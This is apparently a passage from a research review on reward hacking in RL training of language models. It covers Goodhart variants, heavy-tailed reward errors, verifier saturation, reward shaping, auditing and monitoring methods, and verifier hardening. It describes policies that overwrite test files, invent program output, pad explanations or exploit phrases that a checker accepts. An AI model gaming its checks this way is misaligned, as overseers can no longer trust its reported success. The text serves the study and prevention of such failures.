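The entry on KL penalties for over-optimisation comes from runs in which Gao and colleagues varied the penalty. At any given KL distance from the initial policy, the penalty raised the proxy reward but left the true reward unchanged, so it widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

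### Which kind of Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

In the regressional kind, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. If the goal and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a response that scores 4 points above the mean has an expected true reward 2 points above the mean. The expected true reward rises more slowly than the score, but it still rises. Gao and colleagues conclude that regressional effects can't make the true reward peak.

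They attribute the decline mainly to the extremal kind, in which selection moves into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data but stop being better at lengths the data doesn't cover. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In one, the measure is a simplification that was accurate only in the familiar region. In the other, the measure's relationship to the goal is different outside that region, as when wind exceeds the speed an instrument was designed for and the readings come out too low.

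The causal kind arises when someone acts on the measure itself. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes the grades, which raises the scores without any learning. In the adversarial kind, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this with the story of people who bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

Saturation can be explained without adding a fifth kind of Goodhart effect to Manheim and Garrabrant's four. In their model, a regulator permits only states that score at least some threshold c, and applies more pressure by raising c. With a 0/1 verifier, c can't rise above 1. Once every output passes, the regulator can't apply any more pressure, and whatever Goodhart effect has built up stays roughly as it is.

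The type of Goodhart effect depends on the training run. If training only filters the reference policy's outputs, the errors that the verifier accepts survive in their original proportion, much like noise in regressional Goodhart. If the model stops working step by step and makes up program output instead, passing the verifier is no longer evidence of a right answer, which is extremal Goodhart. A policy that overwrites its test file resembles the example of the teacher and the grades, but this could equally be called a cobra effect if the policy is seen as an agent responding to an incentive.

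### When the errors have heavy tails

The harm a noisy measure does also depends on how large its errors can get. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that value grows.

Suppose an output from the reference policy has an error above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy writes such outputs with probability 1/t and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Each such output adds more than t to the score, so the average proxy reward rises by more than 1. The KL divergence is about 0.013 nats if t is 1,000, and about 0.00003 if t is a million. If the new policy's probability of writing these outputs shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/t as t grows, the average proxy reward grows without limit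 while the divergence still goes to zero.

If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy that has hardly changed can't have gained much of it. So when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an enormous proxy reward, almost no KL penalty and no real improvement, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. This isn't possible with light-tailed errors. If the probability of an error above t is e⁻ᵗ, the same change adds close to 1 nat of KL divergence for any large t.

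The result also holds without a KL penalty. Suppose someone accepts only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and heavy-tailed enough, raising the threshold eventually returns the average true reward to its level without selection. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that, in a similar model, the measure and the goal are even negatively correlated among the top scores when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. With normally distributed errors, the effect is weak.

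These theorems show that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. In one test, they searched for text that a reward model would score highly. A policy that 1% of the time wrote the best text they found would increase KL divergence by more than 13 nats and reward by less than 0.03.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. But Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because the errors are not independent of quality.

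Errors that depend on the true reward can do harm even if they aren't heavy-tailed. Suppose the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model errs only on outputs whose true reward is between −1 and 1, with an error of standard deviation 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality. But an extremely high score nearly always belongs to one of these middling outputs with a large error, so selecting for ever higher scores leaves the true reward at 1 or less.

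### Why capped rewards saturate

A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, since no error can be large enough to make a rare output worthwhile. But bounding can also remove incentives the designer wanted. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

A bound also makes saturation possible. A 0/1 verifier gives its top score to every output in the accepted set, so a policy can get the maximum reward every time while still producing many different outputs. A learned reward model gives each response a real number, and two different responses almost never get the same one. Usually only one response has the highest score, so the policy would have to produce that response every time for all score differences to disappear. The scores can still be very close together, as with the accurate but slow reward model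 described earlier, but training rarely makes them equal.

A hard cap turns a graded score into something like a 0/1 verdict. If the trainer replaces every score above 5 with 5, a group of responses that scored 6, 7 and 9 ends up with identical scores.

Developers sometimes accept this on purpose. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO. With the raw reward, the proxy score climbed while the model got worse, and after one pass through the data it won only 0.1% of length-adjusted comparisons against the model it started from. They then subtracted the score of a reference response and passed the difference x through a sigmoid,

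$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. The win rate was 70.8%.

The slope of the sigmoid is σ(1 − σ), the same form as the factor p(1 − p) that shrinks the gradient of a 0/1 verifier. A response with x = 1 gets 0.23 more reward than one with x = 0, but a response with x = 6 gets only 0.004 more than one with x = 5. The method therefore prevents over-optimisation by adding little reward for further increases in x when x is already high, which is where the reward's errors are most dangerous. It still ranks those responses by x, whereas a hard cap would give the same reward to every response above the cap.

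Not every limit on the reward worked. Clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their running average led to a win rate of 0%, perhaps because the limit kept rising with the average. A logarithmic version of the sigmoid, which has a ceiling but no floor, ended at 47.6%, slightly worse than no training.

The benefit was also smaller with GRPO. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the stability of the critic, a network that PPO uses to estimate rewards and GRPO lacks. GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation may also contribute, because it enlarges the differences that the sigmoid compressed.

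### When stopping early helps

In over-optimisation, a better policy existed earlier in the run, so the remedy is to go back to it. However, it is hard to tell when the policy was at its best. Gao and colleagues could tell because they had gold scores. Fu and colleagues suggest stopping when the shaped training reward levels off, since the win rate was still high at that point in their runs. Wang and colleagues list such stopping indicators, along with bounded rewards, among current remedies.

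*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a cautious rule that stops training while further improvement is still certain, given a limit on how much the proxy and the true reward can disagree. The rule prevented the decline in every environment tested, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the attainable reward on average, depending on the environment.

Stopping early does not produce a better model when a run plateaus. In most of the arithmetic runs with a 10% tolerance, stopping at about step 50 of 500 would have saved nine tenths of the computing time but left the model no better. Stopping early can help when a run collapses, because the policy may have been better before it learned to exploit the reward.

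### Both failures in one run

A policy often reaches saturation through over-optimisation. While the verifier still rejects some outputs, the gradient can push the policy towards errors the verifier accepts, and the gradient fades once nearly every output passes. In the runs where Arunkumar and colleagues rewarded the model for citing sufficient features, for instance, it learned to pad its explanations while a third to a half of the steps were already starved.

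The earlier sums run that started with 20% rounding shows how the stages overlap:

| Share of training time | Pass rate | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 92% | 72% |
| About 1.5% | 96% | 73% |
| About 10% | 99% | 69% |
| 100% | 99.9% | 52% |

In the early part of the run, true reward peaks and then declines while the verifier reward rises, like the curve that Gao and colleagues measured. Most of the loss in true reward comes later, in a stretch that looks like saturation because the pass rate gains less than one percentage point in nine tenths of the training time. The gradient there is faint but still favours rounding over column addition. A developer who stopped when the pass rate levelled off at 99% would keep a true reward of 69%. Letting the run continue because nothing seemed to be changing would lower it by another 17 percentage points.

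Reward hacking that stops learning is hardest to distinguish from over-optimisation during a collapse. When Qwen collapsed under the "python" fault, its curves would have looked like over-optimisation until the verifier reward reached its ceiling. The ceiling affects whether a developer can recover the policy by fixing the reward. While a reward model's score is still rising, there is still a gradient, and correcting the reward model's errors can reverse it. After the "python" run, the model almost never produced a right answer, so a corrected checker would have very few right answers to reward.

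## How can a silent verifier be noticed and the signal restored?

Correcting a verifier helps most while the policy still writes some right answers to reward, so it is important to notice early that a run has stopped learning. The easiest measure to watch is the share of starved steps, which any trainer can log. Groups in which every output fails usually mean that the prompts are too hard, so the log should count them separately from groups in which every output passes.

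Even then, the count shows that the signal has gone but not why. In the access-gate experiments, a verifier that ignored the model's reasons starved most steps, but so did the exact verifier on the public access rules, because the task was easy. The count also stays at zero for a trainer that discards uniform groups and samples replacements, so its developer should log how many groups it samples for each one it keeps.

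To find the cause, someone has to check accepted outputs by some means other than the training verifier. The sample can be small, but judging each output correctly is hard. At the end of Qwen's run with the 10% tolerance, about 31% of the model's answers were wrong, and nearly all of the wrong answers passed. A random sample of ten accepted answers would have had about a 97% chance of including a wrong one. If 50 randomly chosen accepted outputs are all correct, the error rate among accepted outputs is probably below 6%.

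An outside judge can do this checking throughout a run. In the protocol of *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the policy answers a set of prompts unlike its training prompts every 20 steps. The training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade each response. The log records the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two scores and the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met. It also records the ordinary training reward, because a remedy could keep the gap small merely by slowing training. The protocol includes no interpretation of the gap's size. Two judges can differ in strictness even on honest responses, so a growing gap is better evidence than a large one.

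### Auditing a verifier before training

Arunkumar and colleagues checked the verifier for problems before training began. For 60 requests to the access gate, they generated explanations, controlling exactly which features each one cited. Some were faithful, some were incomplete, some padded the true reasons with irrelevant ones, and some gave the wrong decision. The exact scorer provided the true reward for each explanation. The selection error is the share of pairs in which the verifier prefers the worse explanation, with ties counting as half.

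| Verifier | Average distance from true reward | Selection error |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 0.629 | 0.504 |
| Sufficiency | 0.239 | 0.208 |
| Noise, 15% of features misread | 0.156 | 0.143 |
| Recall-only | 0.090 | 0.132 |
| Outdated rules, most important rule missing | 0.057 | 0.042 |
| Coarse categories | 0.034 | 0.030 |

The recall-only check gave scores closer to the truth than the noisy verifier did, but it ranked explanations almost as badly. Both produced models that performed well below the exact control. The audit also records whether a verifier scores too high or too low on average. Before the sufficiency run, the researchers correctly predicted that the model would start to cite more features.

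In the damage rule described earlier, the loss of true reward is proportional to the selection error times the fraction of steps that produce an update. This product is 0.04 for the outcome-only check, compared with 0.11 and 0.14 for the two runs with the sufficiency check. The loss per unit of the product was 2.3 times as large for verifiers that score too high as for those that score too low. The fraction of steps that produce an update depends on the policy as well as the verifier, so the audit needs a short pilot run to estimate it.

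Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the work in other configurations and found the same ordering but different constants. The selection errors stayed the same, and verifiers that scored too high again did more harm per unit. The ratio of the slopes was 3.2 this time, with an interval too wide to test its size. Because the losses shrank, an audit can help a developer choose between verifiers but can't predict how many points the choice will lose.

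The result also depends on the examples in the audit. The checker that passes any sum within 10% of the right answer ties each wrong example within that tolerance with the right answer, and ranks every other wrong example correctly. If w is the fraction of wrong examples within the tolerance, the checker's selection error is w/2. It looks perfect if all the wrong examples fall outside the tolerance and useless if they all fall within it.

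The one-sided tolerance tested by Egashira and colleagues did more harm than the two-sided version, even though it accepts half as many wrong answers and so would have half the selection error on evenly spread examples. Selection error counts the pairs that a verifier ranks wrongly but doesn't show where those mistakes push the policy.

One response is to weight ranking mistakes by their likely effect on a particular policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) did this for learned reward models. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, its measures usually predicted performance after training better than plain ranking accuracy did, but their correlation with performance was sometimes still weak.

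### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a detector that needs no outside judge. In their rubric experiments, the policy normally sees only the question. At each checkpoint, they also put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten responses to each of 300 questions. They then have the same policy calculate how probable each response is with the rubric and without it. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token, the self-internalization gap is

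$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\, \ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, \text{rubric}) \,\big]$$

over responses y written with the rubric in view. A response might average −0.8 per token with the rubric and −1.1 without it, which contributes −0.3. As Δ rises towards zero, the policy without the rubric comes to write more as it would if it could read the rubric.

In four runs, the correlation between Δ and the score from a panel of three frontier models was between 0.91 and 0.97. Both quantities rise early in training, which alone produces a high correlation, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. Δ always peaked within 100 steps of the panel score. With the weak judge, both peaked partway through the run, while the training reward was highest at or near the end. A developer watching only the training reward would therefore have had no reason to stop partway. One who stopped at the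 peak of Δ might still be up to four checkpoints early or late.

This is compatible with Moya and colleagues' result that no monitor can reliably detect accepted errors from the training record alone, because Δ also assumes that a policy which can read the rubric writes better responses. If all the correct accepted responses were wrong and all the wrong ones were correct, Δ would have the same values and would be misleading.

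The assumption fails when the rubric leaves something out. With the stronger judge, Δ kept improving until the last checkpoint, although judges comparing responses without the rubric preferred the untrained model on most questions. Δ can therefore help find when a policy stops getting better at the rubric, but it doesn't detect a policy that follows a bad rubric well. Mahmoud and colleagues tested it only on medical and scientific questions, with one training run per configuration. The pattern recurred in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Computing Δ requires 3,000 sampled responses at each checkpoint.

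### Discarding groups that all pass

Some remedies search the verifier's scores for whatever variation remains. DAPO (Yu et al., 2025) discards groups whose outputs all receive the same score, which avoids computing updates that would be zero. To keep the batch full, the trainer has to sample replacements, and the number needed rises quickly as the pass rate approaches 1. With groups of eight, it must sample about 1.8 groups to get one with both passes and failures at a pass rate of 0.9, 13 at 0.99 and 125 at 0.999.

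The extra sampling gives the trainer more of the same signal. Uniform groups contribute nothing to the average update for a prompt, so leaving them out makes that update larger without changing its direction. In the sums example, the extra groups contain a rare slip such as 701, which counts against column addition, but 801 and 800 still get the same reward in every group. In the run that started with 20% rounding, the late decline in true reward would take fewer updates if the trainer kept refilling its batches.

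The method works as intended when a policy really has mastered most of its prompts, because the few outputs the verifier rejects are real mistakes. The same is true of the failure-prefix method by Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, which starts the model partway through one of its rare failed attempts at a saturated problem and finds variation that ordinary sampling would mostly miss. But the verifier decides which attempts count as failures, so an error it accepts can never serve as a starting point.

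Corrections for known error rates don't help with accepted errors either. If a verifier errs at random, a trainer can rescale the rewards to undo the average effect of the noise. Egashira and colleagues note that one such correction, by Cai and colleagues, amounts to changing the learning rate. A higher learning rate may make up for the time lost to random noise, but 800 and 801 still get the same reward.

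### When partial credit backfires

A developer who discovers the 10% tolerance could give exact answers a reward of 1 and estimates within 10% a reward of 0.5. This distinguishes 801 from 800 and produces a signal even when exact answers are rare, but it can still make training slower than giving estimates no reward.

Shang and colleagues' explanation is that gradient ascent changes an output's score at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, as in the earlier calculation for a single prompt. A half-right output that beats the average can therefore gain faster than a fully right one, because the policy produces it much more often.

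Here, all estimates count as one output and all exact answers as another. The table shows how fast the log-odds of an exact answer against an estimate change. In the first case, the policy estimates 30% of the time, answers exactly 2% of the time and is far off the rest of the time. In the second, the policy has already saturated and estimates 98% of the time, with 1% exact and 1% far off.

| Reward for an estimate | 30% estimates, 2% exact | 98% estimates, 1% exact |
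|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.190 | −0.010 |
| 0.5 | −0.082 | +0.005 |
| 0 | +0.026 | +0.020 |

With half credit, the first policy moves towards estimating even though exact answers earn twice as much. The saturated policy moves towards exact answers, but only a quarter as fast as it would if estimates earned nothing. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy drawn to a mediocre output in this way can stay near it for an arbitrarily long time. They call some reward errors beneficial because a verifier that gives a mediocre output less reward than it deserves can steer the policy past it.

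The condition is that the starting policy writes partly right outputs noticeably more often than fully right ones, which is also when developers are most tempted to use partial credit. The theorem assumes exact gradients and a single prompt, so it leaves out the main argument for partial credit. If only 2% of answers are exact, 85% of groups of eight contain no exact answer, so a strict reward would give no signal on most steps. Sampling more outputs or a short phase of supervised training would address this without rewarding estimates.

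### Using a true verifier some of the time

A remedy can rank accepted outputs only if it adds information about which ones are correct. The most direct way to do this is to use an accurate but resource-intensive verifier on some steps and the original one on the rest. Egashira and colleagues tried this with their faulty arithmetic checkers, using the intact checker as the accurate verifier.

For faults that had caused a plateau, using the intact checker on one step in ten was mostly enough to keep the models from stalling, though they learned more slowly than with the intact checker on every step. In a run of 500 steps, the intact checker would be used on 50, checking 12,800 outputs instead of 128,000.

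For a fault that had caused a collapse, using the intact checker on one step in ten slowed the collapse only slightly. Using it on every second step prevented the collapse.

The difference comes from what the faulty checker does on the remaining steps. In a plateau, it soon passes everything, so its steps contribute almost nothing and the policy's direction depends on the occasional true verdicts. Saturation helps in this case, because a verifier with no signal can't undo what the policy learns from the intact checker. In a collapse, the faulty checker still rejects ordinary mistakes and passes the trick, so nine steps push the policy towards the trick for every one that pushes it away. If the pushes were equally strong, the intact checker would have to run on about half the steps to balance them, which is roughly what the experiment found.

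In most runs, the faulty checker's false-positive rate still rose to 1, because the models learned to include the pattern it accepted alongside correct work. For example, a policy might open every answer with "Certainly" and then do the addition correctly. That is harmless for arithmetic, but it would matter if the pattern were itself undesirable, or if the developer later relied on this checker to evaluate the model.

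This method requires a true verifier, which many tasks don't have. The test used planted faults in one arithmetic task. How often a developer would need true verdicts on other tasks depends on whether the fault leads to a plateau or a collapse, which is hard to predict.

### Correcting updates with audits

Moya and colleagues spread the true verdicts over the whole run. Their method, projected audit correction, reveals the correct label of some accepted outputs and uses the errors it finds to adjust each update. One step of the version for sampled outputs goes as follows.

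1. Compute g, the gradient of the pass rate, as in ordinary training.
2. Audit each accepted output with a known probability ρ.
3. Estimate h, the gradient of the probability of accepted errors. Each error found contributes its direction s(y) divided by ρ, every other output contributes zero, and the estimate is the average over all outputs. If ρ is 0.25, each error found counts four times, to make up for the errors that the audits miss.
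4. Remove the part of h that points along g, which leaves
$$h_\perp = h - \frac{h \cdot g}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g$$
5. Move the parameters along g − λh⊥, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

Subtracting h makes the errors rarer, but because outputs share parameters it can make correct outputs rarer too. Step 4 prevents this. Since h⊥ is perpendicular to g, the correction leaves the growth of the pass rate unchanged for the moment, and any probability that it takes from accepted errors must go to correct outputs. With exact gradients and complete audits, the probability of accepted errors changes at the rate

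$$h \cdot g - \lambda \lVert h_\perp \rVert^2$$

so it falls if λ‖h⊥‖² is greater than h · g. In words, the correction has to outweigh ordinary training's push towards the errors.

The method is most useful when the verifier has gone quiet. If every output passes, g is zero and step 4 removes nothing. Let q be the share of the outputs that are errors, and let s_h and s_g be the average directions that make errors and correct outputs more probable. Because the directions average to zero over all outputs, q s_h + (1 − q) s_g = 0, and therefore

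$$h = q\, s_h = q\,(1-q)\,(s_h - s_g)$$

This has the same form as the gradient of a 0/1 verifier, with q, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, in place of the pass rate. Audits therefore restore the signal that the verifier lost. The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 when half the accepted outputs are wrong but about 0.01 when 99% are, so the correction works much better on a plateau than after a collapse.

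Moya and colleagues also bound the share of errors over time. Let D be the strongest push towards errors during training, and let κ be the minimum strength of the correction relative to the share of errors. Then

$$q(t) \le b + \big(q(0) - b\big)\, e^{-\lambda\kappa t}, \qquad b = \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}$$

With D = 0.4 and λκ = 2, for example, the bound settles at 5%. The bound requires the audits to cover every accepted error that the policy writes and the correction to keep its minimum strength. The second condition is hard to meet because, according to the formula for h, the correction fades both when errors predominate and when they become rare.

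### How the correction performed

In the contextual bandits, the policy was initially equally likely to produce correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs. Projected correction made accepted errors rarer and correct outputs more common throughout the run. Subtracting h without the projection made both rarer at first. Training without audits and penalizing the size of the reward gradient each made accepted errors more common.

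When audits covered only a small, fixed part of the possible outputs, errors outside that part remained common. In a version with a small neural network, increasing the coverage brought the final probability of errors close to zero.

The language-model test used the digit-replacement task in which ordinary GRPO had ended with almost no correct outputs. At the end, 97.2% of outputs were correct when every accepted output was audited, and 95.2% were correct when a quarter were audited. The second figure matters more, because a developer who can audit every accepted output could use the auditor as the verifier.

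Auditing a quarter of accepted outputs is still a lot of work. In a run with 256 outputs per step, nearly all accepted, it means about 64 audits per step. That was easy for digit replacement, where a program can check the answer, but it would be expensive if people had to check medical advice. Lowering ρ saves labels but gives each error found more weight, so the estimate of h becomes noisier and a single update may go the wrong way.

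The correction also does not work for any type of accepted output that audits never reach or always label wrongly. If the verifier rejects some correct outputs (false negatives), these may become rarer even while the correction is working, and overall correctness can fall.

Auditors can cover more outputs with a few audits by grouping the outputs and checking examples from each group. Moya and colleagues' method, Grift, groups responses by their gradients, labels each group after someone inspects examples, and filters the responses used for fine-tuning. This reduces the number of audits needed only if errors of the same kind produce similar gradients.

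### Hardening the verifier

A developer can also put the extra knowledge into the verifier, and sometimes little is needed. In the train puzzles, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues nearly closed the gap between verifier reward and true reward just by renaming the trains before checking each answer. The check requires no human labels, just one more run of a logic program for each answer.

The same idea works for sums, even without an answer key. If the model adds 412 and 389 and then 413 and 389, its second answer should be larger by exactly 1. A model that rounds answers 800 both times and fails the check. But a model whose answers are always 40 too high would give 841 and then 842, and pass. Checks on related versions of a task catch only the errors that change when the task changes. In the train puzzles, a wrong rule that happens to fit the trains shown would also pass the renaming check.

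Judging models are harder to repair. Retraining a judge on text that fooled it adds correct labels for those failures, but the policy can find others. Fine-tuning can also create new vulnerabilities, as it did for one type of attack on the small verifier of Huang, Zeng and colleagues. Text that fools the judge today poorly predicts what a better policy will write. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier without access to reference answers rejected 68% of wrong outputs from weak generators but only 17% of those from strong ones. As the policy changes, someone must therefore label new failures and retrain the judge on them.

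Changing the type of judge may help more. Gupta and Joshi report that verifiers that write out a verdict were fooled by simple patterns in up to 77.9% of cases, whether or not they had been fine-tuned, while verifiers that classify an answer directly stayed robust. Adding judges helps less when they make similar mistakes. In one measurement, the mistakes of nine frontier judges were so similar that together the judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

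Tests added to strengthen a weak suite can wrongly reject correct solutions. In a study of coding agents that Gupta and Joshi describe, tests that a language model wrote for this purpose were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the known correct solution. A developer can easily catch these defects by running new tests against a solution known to be right, if one exists.

Gupta and Joshi also find that researchers have tested most remedies against only one kind of error. A method that recovers the performance lost to random noise may do nothing about a phrase that always passes, and a stricter test suite may slow learning by rejecting good programs.

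### Which errors to fix first

Few developers can remove every error from a verifier, so it matters which ones they remove. In the multiplication task, Li and colleagues compared two patches that removed equally many accepted errors and found true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart, over ten seeds. The verifier's error rate would be the same with either patch.

Their explanation is that a fix helps more when it targets a mistake the model repeats across prompts. In the earlier example, the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on 48 of 64 prompts, and the push towards that answer was +0.25 at a pass rate of 0.5.

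If a patch makes the verifier reject the answer on 24 of those prompts, the fraction of prompts where it is accepted falls to 0.375 and the push becomes −0.125. Those 24 prompts now count against the mistake, and because the model shares parameters across prompts, the mistake becomes rarer even on the 24 where the verifier still accepts it. If the patch instead removes 24 unrelated mistakes, each from a different prompt, the push on the shared mistake stays at +0.25.

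Shang and colleagues' theory supports a similar priority. They prove that wrong rewards have little effect if the starting policy hardly ever writes the affected outputs, even when training uses exact gradients. But the guarantee weakens exponentially with training time. In their bound, with output features of length 1 and a reward error of 1, keeping the policy within 0.01 of the path it would follow with correct rewards for one unit of time requires the affected outputs to start with a total probability below about one in a million. The trick that came to dominate on the LeetCode problems began at 0.09%, so a developer shouldn't dismiss an error just because it is rare at first.

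Choosing patches this way takes more work than counting errors, because someone has to sample the policy's accepted outputs, find out which are wrong and see which mistakes recur across prompts. Li and colleagues tested the idea on a transformer with about 100,000 parameters and 100 possible answers, where they could compute every probability exactly. In a large model, two outputs can make the same mistake in different words, so recognising that a mistake recurs requires judgement.
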